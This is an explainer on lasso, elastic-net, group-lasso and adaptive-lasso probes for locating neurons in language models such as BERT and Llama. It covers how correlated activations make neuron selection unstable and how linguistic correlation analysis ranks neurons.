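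Whether the lasso can leave R out depends on the signs of the true weights as well as the correlations. If Q's true weight were −0.50, R's total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could leave R out. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 examples and a third variable that was the sum of two-thirds of each of the other two, plus noise. With true weights of 2 and 3 on the other two, the lasso selected the third variable first and never dropped it. With weights of −2 and 3, a suitable penalty excluded it.

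With only two variables, the condition always holds unless they are perfectly correlated, so more data eventually resolves the choice between A and B but doesn't help with R.

A simple case gives a feel for larger sets. Take q relevant neurons with positive weights and a correlation of r with each other, and one irrelevant neuron with a positive correlation of t with each of them. The condition becomes

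q × t < 1 + (q − 1) × r

If t equals r, the condition holds for every r below 1, so high correlations do no harm here as long as they are uniform. The condition can fail when an irrelevant neuron is more correlated with the relevant neurons than they are with each other. With ten mutually uncorrelated relevant neurons, a t of 0.10 is enough to break it, though a correlation that small would look harmless in a list of pairwise correlations.

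Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds. With 8 variables, half of them relevant, it held in 33.8% of cases. With 256 variables, it held in 19.5% of cases when 32 were relevant, and in none of 1,000 cases when 64 were. Activations don't have random correlations, so these percentages won't carry over to probes, but most probes have far more than 256 variables.

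The theorem also fits probes only loosely because it assumes there is a true set of neurons for the lasso to recover. No such set exists, since a word isn't a verb because of some weighted sum of BERT's activations. The nearest equivalent is the set of neurons with nonzero weights in the best linear probe on unlimited data, and that set might include nearly every neuron. A neuron that mixes information from several others can still displace them or be selected alongside them.

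### Why activations are correlated

Some correlation is unavoidable among neurons that predict the same label. If two neurons each have a correlation of 0.50 with a label and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.25. The network's architecture and training add much more correlation.

The strongest correlations come from the way transformers pass information between layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Coordinate 17 after layer 12 is therefore coordinate 17 after layer 11 plus layer 12's contribution. If that contribution is unrelated to the old value and has half its standard deviation, the old and new values have a correlation of 0.89. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this correlation in Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), recording the residual stream twice per layer on 1,000 samples of text. The correlation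 between one recording of a coordinate and the next was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth.

A table that joins all the layers of this model therefore holds 32 successive versions of the same 4,096 coordinates. If a lasso probe selects coordinate 17 in layer 12, the same coordinate in layer 11 or 13 would probably have worked almost as well, so the choice of layer is no more certain than the choice of neuron. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) uses a different method and finds similar redundancy in the second half of OLMo-2, where a few combinations of layers account for most of the structure.

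Neurons also duplicate each other within a layer. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted strongly correlated pairs of feed-forward neurons in the first, middle and last layers of two models, using activations on yes/no questions. With a cutoff of 0.8 in absolute correlation, they found 907,352 pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. On average, each neuron has about 59 strongly correlated partners in Phi-2 and 1.3 in Llama-2-7B, although the pairs may well be concentrated in a few large groups. A lasso's choices could therefore be much more arbitrary in one model than in another of broadly similar size.

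Other properties are spread thinly over many neurons that are only loosely correlated. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies feed-forward neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. The average correlation is about 0.24 between neurons for the same role and 0.10 between neurons for different roles. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) studies neurons that matter for predicting rare words, and measures how many independent dimensions a group's activations occupy relative to its size. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, this ratio is 0.72 for rare-word neurons and 0.89 for random ones, so the rare-word neurons overlap more but are far from copies of each other.

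A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to make any two neurons interchangeable, but it still matters for the irrepresentable condition. With 20 relevant neurons correlated at that level, the formula above limits an irrelevant neuron's correlation with them to about 0.28. A neuron for another role, with a correlation of 0.10, would not be selected. A redundant neuron for the same role would need a correlation only slightly above the average to be selected.

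Pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy, because a neuron may be predictable from several others without correlating strongly with any one of them. R, for example, has a correlation of only 0.60 with each of P and Q, but together they account for 72% of its variance. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of redundancy among attention heads, the components that move information between words. In Llama-3.1 8B and two other models, a linear combination of a few other heads' activations closely approximates a head's own.

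### Stable predictions from unstable sets

Predictions can stay similar even when the selected neurons change. With identical neurons, every solution makes exactly the same predictions. With the near-duplicates, a probe that uses only A and a probe that uses only B have scores with a correlation of 0.95 and explain 25% and 22% of the variation in the label, so someone who only needs a classifier can use either.

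Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, tested how interchangeable correlated neurons are in practice. They grouped BERT's 9,984 neurons by the correlations of their activations, without using labels, and picked one neuron at random from each group. Classifiers trained on only these neurons matched the average accuracy of the full set across a range of language tasks, with 85% of the neurons removed for BERT and 92% for XLNet, another transformer. Neurons with correlations as low as about 0.3 counted as similar, so most of the discarded neurons weren't near-copies. With a stricter cutoff of about 0.7, around 95% of the groups lay within one layer or neighbouring layers.

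In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained lasso probes on two sets of questions. The two probes selected no neurons in common, yet each ranked the answers to the other set better than chance.

This stability depends on the correlations staying the same. A and B may be correlated in news articles but not in legal contracts or computer code. If only A still correlates with the property in those texts, a probe that happened to select B will fail, and no one could have predicted the failure from the original test score.

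Selected sets can also be fairly stable. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained lasso probes on 9,216 neurons from all 12 layers of BERT to distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. They standardized the activations and fitted each probe 15 times on different portions of 7,500 texts. The average Jaccard similarity between two selected sets was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the language model, while random sets of the same size would score below 0.01. For texts by GPT-2, a typical fit selected about 85 neurons. Sixty neurons appeared in at least 12 of the 15 fits, and 146 appeared at least once.

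These figures are encouraging, but they overstate how stable the selected sets would be on new data, because any two of the 15 training sets shared at least three-quarters of their texts. At the same C of 0.005, the similarity for GPT-2 fell from 0.68 with 7,500 texts to 0.46 with 2,000. Some of that drop must also come from overlap, since samples of 7,500 used nearly all the available texts and so shared most of them. Weakening the penalty tenfold at 7,500 texts raised the average number of selected neurons from 103 to 505 and lowered the similarity to 0.49.

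The lasso can select the same neurons every time and still leave out most of the informative ones. In four of the six language models they studied, Blicharz and Grunwald found between 238 and 784 neurons that could each separate human from machine text fairly well alone, with an AUC of at least 0.7, or at most 0.3 for neurons that respond to human text. The lasso kept only 58 to 74 neurons on average for these models, and the two sets overlapped little.

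Keeping only the neurons that recur across fits, as Blicharz and Grunwald do for part of their analysis, removes many accidental choices, but it can also discard informative neurons that have close substitutes. If ten neurons are near-copies of one another and each fit selects one of them more or less at random, every fit uses their shared information, but each neuron appears in only about a tenth of the fits. A filter that keeps only neurons selected in at least 80% of fits would discard all ten. A researcher can guard against this by grouping correlated neurons and then counting how often the lasso selects any member of each group.

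## How does an L2 term spread weight across redundant neurons?

An L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is larger for one large weight than for several small ones with the same total. If neurons carry the same information, splitting the weight among them therefore gives the lowest penalty. An elastic net tends to select near-identical neurons together rather than keep one and drop the rest. But each neuron then has a smaller weight, so it ranks lower by weight size.

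### Equal weights for identical neurons

Suppose neurons A and B have exactly the same activations, and the probe needs a total weight of 0.40 from them. The L1 penalty is the same for every split, but the L2 penalty is not:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

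The predictions are also the same for every split, so the equal split minimizes the total loss for any positive λ2. Zou and Hastie prove this for any strictly convex penalty. Replacing two different weights on identical neurons with their average always lowers such a penalty and leaves the predictions unchanged, so a probe with unequal weights can't be at the minimum.

A probe that stops training early may not reach the minimum, though. In plain gradient descent, the loss gradient changes the weights of identical neurons by the same amount at every step, so only the L2 penalty shrinks a gap between them. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ2 of 0.01, about 90% of the initial gap remains after 10,000 steps. Random initialization can therefore leave identical neurons with different weights.

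### The two near-copies again

In the earlier example, A and B had a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.50 and 0.47 with the label. At λ1 = 0.10, the lasso gave A a weight of 0.40 and B zero. B only just missed out, because its covariance with the remaining error was 0.09 and it needed more than 0.10. An L2 term shrinks A's weight, which leaves more of the error for B to explain, and B enters once λ2 exceeds about 0.027. With squared loss and λ1 still at 0.10, the weights are:

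| λ2 | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lasso) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

When both weights are positive, the gap between them is

(A's correlation with the label − B's correlation with the label) / (1 − ρ + λ2)

where ρ is the correlation between A and B. Without an L2 term, the denominator is 0.05, so any difference in the label correlations is multiplied by 20. With λ2 = 0.5 it is multiplied by only 1.8. Raising B's label correlation from 0.47 to 0.53 made the lasso switch from A alone to B alone. The elastic net with λ2 = 0.5 keeps both, and the weights move from 0.18 and 0.13 to 0.14 and 0.20. B still overtakes A, but a small sampling error no longer decides which of them appears in the results at all.

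The formula also shows that λ2 makes little difference until it is comparable to 1 − ρ, which is 0.05 here. Logistic loss has at most a quarter of the curvature of squared loss, so a λ2 of about 0.0125 already has a similar effect. Dalvi and colleagues chose a λ2 of 0.00001 for LCA, which could even out the weights only among neurons that are almost exact copies.

### A limit on the gap

Zou and Hastie prove a general limit that doesn't depend on how many other neurons the probe has. If two neurons have weights of the same sign, and the neurons and the label are standardized, then

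|w_i − w_j| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ2

The proof takes three steps:

1. With an L2 term, a selected neuron with a positive weight has a covariance of λ1 + λ2w with the remaining error, instead of just λ1. Subtracting this condition for neuron j from the one for neuron i cancels λ1. So λ2(w_i − w_j) equals the average of (z_i − z_j) times the remaining error.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the standard deviation of z_i − z_j times the typical size (root mean square) of the remaining error. For standardized neurons, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)).
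3. The typical size of the remaining error is at most 1. The probe could have set every weight to zero, which would leave the label itself as the error, and the label has a standard deviation of 1.

The paper scales each column to have length 1 instead of standard deviation 1, and it neither halves nor averages the squared error. As a result, λ2 has the same value in the paper as here, but the paper's λ1 is 2√n times the λ1 used here. The label isn't standardized, so its size also appears in the bound. The printed theorem uses the sum of the label's absolute values as that size, while the proof uses the label's Euclidean length. Both versions are true, but the proof's is tighter because the Euclidean length is never larger than the sum.

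The bound is very loose for ordinary correlations. For A and B with λ2 = 0.5, it allows a gap of 0.63 between their weights, but the actual gap is 0.05. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 at this λ2 would require a correlation above 0.9996. The theorem explains why near-copies get similar weights, but it is not much use for predicting a particular pair's weights. It also applies to strongly negatively correlated neurons after the sign of one is flipped, so their weights have similar sizes and opposite signs.

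Probes normally use logistic loss, and the result carries over. Wang, Zhu and Zou, in *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine*, prove a similar bound for any classification loss with a limited slope, including logistic loss. They sum the loss over the examples, but after conversion to an average loss and standardized neurons, the bound is again √(2(1 − ρ))/λ2. The remaining error in logistic regression always lies between −1 and 1, so its typical size can't exceed 1 here either. (The printed proof loses a factor of two when it averages the two weights, but the three steps above give the bound as stated.)

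Their version also drops the requirement that the weights have the same sign, and it holds when one of them is zero. So if a neuron's weight is larger than the bound, the probe must also select its near-copy. At ρ = 0.999 and λ2 = 0.5, the bound is 0.09. Two such neurons with label correlations of about 0.50 would each get a weight of around 0.16, so neither could be left out.

### Why copies sink in a ranking

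Now take m identical neurons whose correlation with the label is z. They share one weight, w, and together they explain m × w of the correlation. Setting what remains, z − mw, equal to λ1 + λ2w gives

w = (z − λ1) / (m + λ2)

Compare them with neuron C, which has a label correlation of only 0.35 and is unrelated to the others. At λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.2, C has a weight of 0.25/1.2 = 0.21. If there are two copies at z = 0.50, each has a weight of 0.40/2.2 = 0.18 and ranks below C. More copies sink further:

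| Copies with z = 0.50 | Weight of each | Total weight of the group | Label correlation at which an unrelated neuron ties with each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The rule for selecting neurons therefore matters even more than it does for the lasso. Keeping every non-zero weight selects all ten copies. Ranking by weight places the copies behind C and any other neuron whose label correlation is above 0.15. A cutoff based on total weight can also leave out the copies. Together they hold 65% of the weight, but a rule that takes the largest weights until they add up to a quarter of the total would select only C, which holds 35%.

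The lasso would have given one copy a weight of 0.40 and ranked it first. A lasso ranking misses the other nine copies, and an elastic-net ranking can miss all ten. Summing the weights within each group of correlated neurons before ranking avoids this, since the group's total hardly depends on the number of copies.

Ranking neurons by when they enter the regularization path also avoids this problem. As λ1 falls with λ2 fixed, all the copies enter at λ1 = 0.50, however many there are, and C enters at 0.35. With λ2 = 0.5, the near-copies A and B also enter before C, at 0.50 and about 0.42, although C's weight is larger than B's at λ1 = 0.1. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) uses elastic-net paths this way to study image classifiers. The features that entered early for an object category were more closely related to it in meaning.

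Results from language models suggest, but don't prove, that dilution affects real rankings. Fan and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons that different methods selected in BERT. The lasso and the elastic net shared up to 64% of their neurons, while ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. The paper suggests that ridge's top neurons may be correlated and carry redundant knowledge, so they may not be the most predictive. The formula above suggests nearly the opposite, because neurons with many copies should rank lower under ridge, leaving more distinctive ones at the top.

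The paper's accuracy figures fit this second explanation better. Classifiers trained on ridge's top 30 neurons averaged 0.95, and those trained on the lasso's averaged 0.93. With 100 neurons, the averages were 0.98 and 0.96. Measuring the correlations among each method's top neurons would show which explanation is right.

### More neurons at the same λ1

At a fixed λ1, raising λ2 usually increases k. The threshold for a neuron to enter the probe stays at λ1, but the L2 term shrinks the weights already in the probe. This leaves more error, so neurons correlated with the selected ones can pass the threshold. If all the neurons are uncorrelated, λ2 has no effect on k.

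The L2 term also removes the lasso's limit of selecting at most n neurons from n examples. Zou and Hastie show this by rewriting the elastic net as a lasso on a longer table, which adds one artificial example for each neuron. In that example, only that neuron is active and the label is zero, so any weight on the neuron causes an error. With D neurons, the longer table has n + D rows, so the limit no longer prevents the probe from selecting all of them. With 1,000 sentences, an elastic-net probe on Llama-3.1-8B could in principle select all 131,072 neurons.

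The paper's leukaemia example had 38 training samples, so the lasso could have selected at most 38 genes. The elastic net selected 45 and classified all 34 test samples correctly. One simulation had 15 relevant variables, in three groups of five near-copies, and 25 noise variables. The lasso selected a median of 11 variables and the elastic net a median of 16, and the elastic net's prediction error was about a quarter lower.

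### Towards one neuron at a time

As λ2 becomes very large, the weights become so small that including one neuron barely changes the error left for the others to fit. Each weight then depends almost entirely on that neuron's own correlation r with the label. If r exceeds λ1, the weight is approximately (r − λ1)/λ2, so the probe selects every such neuron and ranks them by r. Zou and Hastie call this limit univariate soft thresholding.

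A neuron's weight reflects what the neuron adds to the others when λ2 is small, but what it can do alone when λ2 is very large. Small and very large values of λ2 can therefore give very different lists of neurons, as Blicharz and Grunwald found for four of their six language models.

Fitting each feature separately sometimes predicts better than the lasso. In Zou and Hastie's reanalysis of the prostate cancer data, cross-validation chose λ2 = 1,000, which is large enough that the elastic net effectively does this. Its test error was 24% lower than the lasso's, but the difference is uncertain because there were only 30 test patients.

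A large λ2 makes a probe less useful for interpreting neurons because the L2 term raises the weight of neurons that merely mix information from others, along with near-copies that the lasso wrongly left out. In the earlier example, neuron R's label correlation of 0.60 came entirely from P and Q, which each had a label correlation of 0.50, and the best unpenalized probe gave R no weight. At λ1 = 0.1, the lasso gives R a weight of 0.07 and P and Q 0.36 each. Adding an L2 term with λ2 = 0.5 raises R's weight to 0.18 and lowers the other two to 0.20. Above λ2 = 0.8, R has the largest weight.

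### The naive elastic net and its correction

If a neuron is uncorrelated with the others, its weight under the elastic net is (r − λ1)/(1 + λ2), where r is its correlation with the label. The L1 penalty subtracts from the weight, and the L2 penalty then divides what is left. At λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.5, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40 and then to 0.27. Zou and Hastie call this version the naive elastic net, because the second shrinkage adds bias without reducing the variance much. In one of their simulations, the naive elastic net had an error of 5.70, compared with 3.06 for the lasso.

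Their correction multiplies every weight by 1 + λ2, which brought the error down to 2.51. This restores the uncorrelated neuron's lasso weight of 0.40 and raises the weights of A and B from 0.18 and 0.13 to 0.28 and 0.19. A lasso would give exactly these weights if the correlation between A and B were 0.95/1.5 = 0.63 instead of 0.95. The corrected elastic net is equivalent to a lasso with the correlations between neurons reduced, so the neurons displace each other less easily.

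The correction multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it doesn't change which neurons are selected, how they rank, or their shares of the total weight. It matters mainly when a researcher uses prediction error to choose the penalty strengths. Scikit-learn's objective and the LCA objective are both the naive version. Retraining a probe on the selected neurons removes most of the shrinkage in either case.

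### How software sets the two strengths

Scikit-learn asks for a total strength and a mixing ratio, *l1_ratio*, instead of λ1 and λ2. In its logistic regression class, which uses the inverse strength C, the conversion is:

λ1 = l1_ratio / (nC)

λ2 = (1 − l1_ratio) / (nC)

Changing the ratio alone therefore changes both strengths. With 2,000 examples, C = 0.005 and a ratio of 1, the probe is a lasso with λ1 = 0.1. Lowering the ratio to 0.5 gives λ1 = λ2 = 0.05. The probe will probably select more neurons, but part of the increase comes from halving λ1 rather than from grouping. Halving C as well isolates the effect of the L2 term, because it keeps λ1 at 0.1 and sets λ2 to 0.1.

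Sources also define the mixing ratio differently. In scikit-learn, a ratio of 0.9 gives nearly a lasso, but Zou and Hastie define their mixing parameter α as λ2/(λ1 + λ2), so an α of 0.9 gives nearly ridge.

NeuroX, the Python toolkit that implements LCA, takes separate L1 and L2 strengths, but its L2 penalty uses the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas the LCA papers use the sum itself. According to the documentation, this makes no difference to the result because the strength can be rescaled to compensate. Rescaling does let a researcher obtain the same range of probes, but the same strength setting has a different effect under each penalty. A strength of λ on the square root acts like a λ2 of λ divided by the overall size of the weights. If that size is 10, a setting of 0.01 acts like a λ2 of 0.001. The size covers the whole weight matrix, so in a probe for many parts of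 speech, the effective penalty on the noun weights depends on the weights for every other label.

### Choosing both strengths when accuracy is flat

The standard way to choose λ1 and λ2 for prediction is cross-validation over a grid. Zou and Hastie suggest trying a few values of λ2, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, computing the whole λ1 path for each, and keeping the pair with the lowest error.

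With redundant neurons, that error may hardly change across much of the grid. The lasso's score for A and B, which uses only A, has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, compared with 0.49 for the elastic net's score at λ2 = 0.5. Accuracy can't reliably distinguish these two probes, although the lasso selects one neuron and the elastic net selects two. Choosing the penalty pair with the highest accuracy would then mean choosing neurons based on a difference in the third decimal place.

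Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, add a second criterion. For each of 49 combinations of λ1 and λ2, they rank the neurons and compute

score = 0.5 × (accuracy with the top 20% − accuracy with the bottom 20%) − 0.5 × (accuracy lost to the penalty)

The accuracy lost to the penalty is the unpenalized probe's accuracy minus the penalized probe's, with both using all neurons. The score is high when the ranking separates useful neurons from useless ones and the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy much. Both parts count equally, so a combination that loses five points of accuracy still scores higher if it widens the gap between the top and bottom neurons by more than five points.

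The 2023 paper's text and pseudocode measure the gap differently, and the choice could affect which penalty scores better. The text describes masking all the other neurons in the trained probe, just as *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) sets them to zero after training. The pseudocode instead trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons.

A very sparse probe scores well under masking because its bottom neurons all have zero weight, leaving it nothing to predict from. With retraining, a new probe trained on the bottom neurons may draw on useful copies that the lasso dropped. Those copies narrow the gap, so retraining favours penalties that keep copies together near the top.

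A simpler approach is to decide in advance what the list of neurons is for. A small λ2 suits a researcher who wants a short list that predicts well, and a larger one suits someone who wants to know which neurons carry the information at all. In both cases, it helps to fix k, adjust λ1 to reach it at several values of λ2, and report which neurons appear every time. If the list changes a lot with λ2 but accuracy doesn't, the data give no reason to prefer one list over another.

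### Clustering the neurons first

Neurons can also be grouped before the probe is trained. In their 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues clustered the neurons, kept one at random from each cluster, and ran LCA on those they kept. To form the clusters, they recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |correlation|. Hierarchical clustering then repeatedly merged the groups with the smallest average distance between their members, up to a chosen cutoff.

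Keeping one representative per cluster prevents dilution because each cluster then has only one column in the table. In the example with ten copies, the representative would have a weight of 0.33 and rank above C, which has a weight of 0.21. The lasso's choice also becomes less arbitrary, since few close substitutes remain.

The full procedure first discarded the upper layers that a task didn't need. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, this reduced 9,984 neurons to 2,304, and clustering and LCA then reduced them to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. The aim was a classifier that needed less compute, so it didn't matter much which neuron represented each cluster. It does matter when locating a property, so in that case the report should list the clusters with all their members. NeuroX has one function that returns the cluster of every neuron and another that picks a random neuron from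 each cluster.

The clustering doesn't use the labels, so it can discard a neuron that matters for the property. Suppose a cluster's representative has no correlation with the label. A neuron that has a correlation of 0.95 with the representative can still have a correlation of up to 0.31 with the label. If its correlation with the representative is only 0.3, that limit rises to 0.95. The 2020 study's correlation cutoff of about 0.3 was fine for average accuracy across many tasks, but it is risky for finding particular neurons. A higher cutoff is safer, though it leaves more redundant neurons for the probe to handle.

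### Group lasso and adaptive lasso

Once the groups are known, a group lasso can select them as units without discarding any members. For each group of m neurons, the penalty is

λ × √m × √(sum of the group's squared weights)

The outer square root makes the penalty act on a whole group the way L1 acts on a single weight. If the group's combined covariance is large enough to outweigh the penalty, its neurons enter together; otherwise, all their weights are zero. Within a selected group, the squared terms favour an even split. For m identical neurons, each weight is (z − λ)/m and the total is z − λ, the same as for a single neuron, so groups should be ranked by their total weights.

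The researcher has to define the groups. They can be clusters of correlated neurons or, in a transformer, the same coordinate of the residual stream across layers. Grouping by coordinate would turn the 131,072 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into 4,096 groups of 32. A selected group would then identify a coordinate but not a layer, which is reasonable given how similar successive layers are. In a probe with many labels, a group can instead contain all the weights of one neuron, so that the penalty keeps or drops the neuron for all labels at once.

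The adaptive lasso trains a first probe and then gives each neuron its own L1 penalty, usually λ1 divided by the absolute value of the neuron's weight in that probe. A neuron with a large first weight gets a small penalty, so its weight shrinks less, while a neuron with a first weight near zero gets a large penalty. This solves the problem with neuron R if the first probe is trained without a penalty on plenty of data. R's first weight is then close to zero, so the second probe drops R and keeps P and Q.

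The method can make selection worse when neurons are redundant. If the first probe is unpenalized, A gets a weight of 0.55 and B gets −0.05, so B's penalty in the second round is about eleven times A's. A ridge probe gives a more even start, but it divides the weight among redundant copies. With λ2 = 0.2, ten copies with a label correlation of 0.50 each get a first weight of 0.05, while C, with a correlation of 0.35, gets 0.29. For any λ1 between about 0.025 and 0.10, the second probe then keeps C and drops all ten copies.

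Li, Jia and colleagues, in *A New Support Vector Machine for Microarray Classification and Adaptive Gene Selection*, use an adaptive elastic net with individually weighted L1 and L2 penalties. They wanted to keep correlated genes together while shrinking large weights less, and they tested the method on leukaemia data. An adaptive penalty on neurons should be applied after clustering them, or each neuron's penalty should be based on its cluster's total weight in the first fit, so that a neuron isn't penalized for having copies.

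## How does linguistic correlation analysis rank neurons?

Linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) trains one elastic-net probe for a whole set of labels, such as all the parts of speech, and ranks neurons by the size of their weights, not by whether the weights are zero. For each label, LCA selects the neurons with the largest weights until those weights make up a chosen share of the label's total weight. It then gradually raises the share and ranks neurons by the order in which it selects them.

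The main attraction of ranking neurons by a trained probe's weights is that it takes only one training run, which gives a separate ranking for every label. Durrani and colleagues also considered testing every subset of neurons, or adding one neuron at a time and retraining after each addition, but neither is feasible with thousands of neurons.

### From words to weights

Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 sentences labelled by automatic taggers. The activations came from a recurrent translation model with 2,000 neurons in its encoder, and from a recurrent language model. Later work on BERT combined the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it, for a total of 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

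Transformers split many words into pieces, so one word can have several activation vectors. For example, BERT splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s". The LCA studies of transformers use the activations of the last piece. The NeuroX toolkit can also use the first piece or an average (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023, *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*). The last piece often contains the grammatical ending, so using it may make some parts of speech easier to predict.

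With several labels, the probe turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of label l = e^(score of l) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

With one weight per neuron for each of 44 part-of-speech tags, a BERT probe has 439,296 weights.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to a neuron's weight for every label doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a neuron is active only on verbs, and the labels are verb, noun and other. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. The L1 penalty is lower for 1, 0 and 0, which have the smaller sum of absolute values (1 against 1.33). The L2 penalty is lower for ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓, which have the smaller sum of squares (0.67 against 1). The penalty therefore affects whether this neuron counts only towards verbs or towards nouns as well.

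### Cutting by weight mass

For each label, LCA sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. A large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one, so a top neuron for nouns may be one whose activity makes the probe less likely to predict a noun.

The weight mass of a label is the sum of its absolute weights. To select neurons at a share of p%, LCA goes down the sorted list until the running total reaches p% of the mass. Two labels with the same mass can need different numbers of neurons:

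| Weights for the label | Weight mass | Neurons needed for 25% | Neurons needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| ten weights of 0.2 | 2.0 | 3 | 5 |

At 25% the target is 0.5. The weight of 0.9 exceeds it alone, while the equal weights reach 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6.

Dalvi and colleagues used the 25% cut to count the "salient" neurons for each label, and used the counts to describe some properties as focused and others as distributed. The count is useful for comparing labels, but it isn't the number of neurons that carry the property. In the second row, the count is three even though ten neurons contribute equally.

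NeuroX also has a function that compares each weight with the label's largest weight. With a threshold of half the maximum, the two labels would have two and ten salient neurons, so the second label looks even more distributed than it does at 25% of the mass. The documentation describes the function's threshold parameter as a fraction of the maximum, but the code divides the maximum by this parameter. A user who wants a threshold of half the maximum therefore has to enter 2, because entering 0.5 sets the threshold at twice the largest weight and selects no neurons.

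### Merging the labels into one ranking

To rank neurons for a whole task, LCA starts with a small share p, selects neurons for every label at that share, and puts them at the top of the list. It then repeatedly raises p and appends any newly selected neurons until p reaches 100%.

Call the neurons in the first row of the table V1 to V5, for verbs, and those in the second row N1 to N10, for nouns. If p rises in steps of 25 percentage points, the ranking grows like this:

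| p | Selected for verbs | Selected for nouns | New in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | V1 | N1–N3 | V1, N1, N2, N3 |
| 50% | V1, V2 | N1–N5 | V2, N4, N5 |
| 75% | V1–V3 | N1–N8 | V3, N6, N7, N8 |
| 100% | V1–V5 | N1–N10 | V4, V5, N9, N10 |

Using shares prevents a label with large weights from crowding out a label with small ones. But it also favours labels whose weight is spread across more neurons, because they add more neurons at each step. For example, V2 has a weight of 0.5 but ranks behind three neurons with weights of 0.2. Smaller steps make this worse. With steps of one percentage point, V2 enters at 46%, after N1 to N5.

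The merged ranking also favours neurons that specialise in one label. A neuron's position depends only on the label for which it enters earliest, so a neuron that is moderately useful for all 44 parts of speech can rank below one that matters for a single rare tag.

Neurons that enter at the same step have no meaningful order. In the example, V1 could come fourth, although its weight is 4.5 times that of N1. NeuroX collects the new neurons in a Python set, which doesn't record their weights, and the documentation warns that the order between two cutoffs is arbitrary. The function returns the positions of the cutoffs, so users can avoid cutting the list in the middle of a step.

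Each step can add many neurons to the ranking at once. By default, NeuroX raises p one percentage point at a time. If 1% of the neurons are selected for each of 44 labels, and the selections are unrelated, together they cover about 36% of the network. Users can choose finer steps, but this doesn't change the size of the first step, at p = 0%. The code always includes the neuron that reaches the target share, so every label contributes its top neuron even at 0%. For part-of-speech tagging, up to 44 neurons therefore tie for first place.

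### The 2019 penalty grid

Dalvi and colleagues chose λ1 and λ2 by training probes for English part-of-speech tagging over a grid of values. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Strength | λ1 alone | λ2 alone | Both at this strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 94.01 |
| 0.000001 | 93.95 | 94.01 | 93.95 |
| 0.00001 | 93.41 | 94.01 | 93.40 |
| 0.0001 | 90.87 | 93.99 | 90.85 |
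| 0.001 | 82.80 | 93.71 | 82.71 |
| 0.01 | 47.73 | 91.28 | 46.06 |
| 0.1 | 14.30 | 80.51 | 14.30 |

All the experiments use a strength of 0.00001 for both the L1 and L2 penalties, which lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.6 points. A much stronger L1 penalty would have made the probe hard to defend as a measure of what the network encodes. Guessing each word's most frequent tag scores 91.6% on the English test set, and the probe scores below that when λ1 is 0.0001. When λ1 is 0.1, the probe presumably gives every word the same tag.

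The chosen λ2 has no visible effect on accuracy, since the probe scores 93.41% with the L1 term alone and 93.40% with both the L1 and L2 terms. Dalvi and colleagues wanted a balance between individual neurons and correlated groups, but the grid can't show whether they achieved it because it records accuracy, not changes in the ranking. Judging by the numbers, the 2019 probe was close to a pure L1 probe.

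The λ values in LCA papers probably apply to an average loss, which makes the penalties far stronger than the published formula implies. That formula adds up the loss over all words, and 20,000 sentences contain hundreds of thousands of words. Against a total that large, a λ1 of 0.001 should make no noticeable difference, yet the score drops 11 points in the grid. NeuroX averages the loss over each batch of words before adding the penalties, which fits the grid much better.

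### Scoring the penalties automatically

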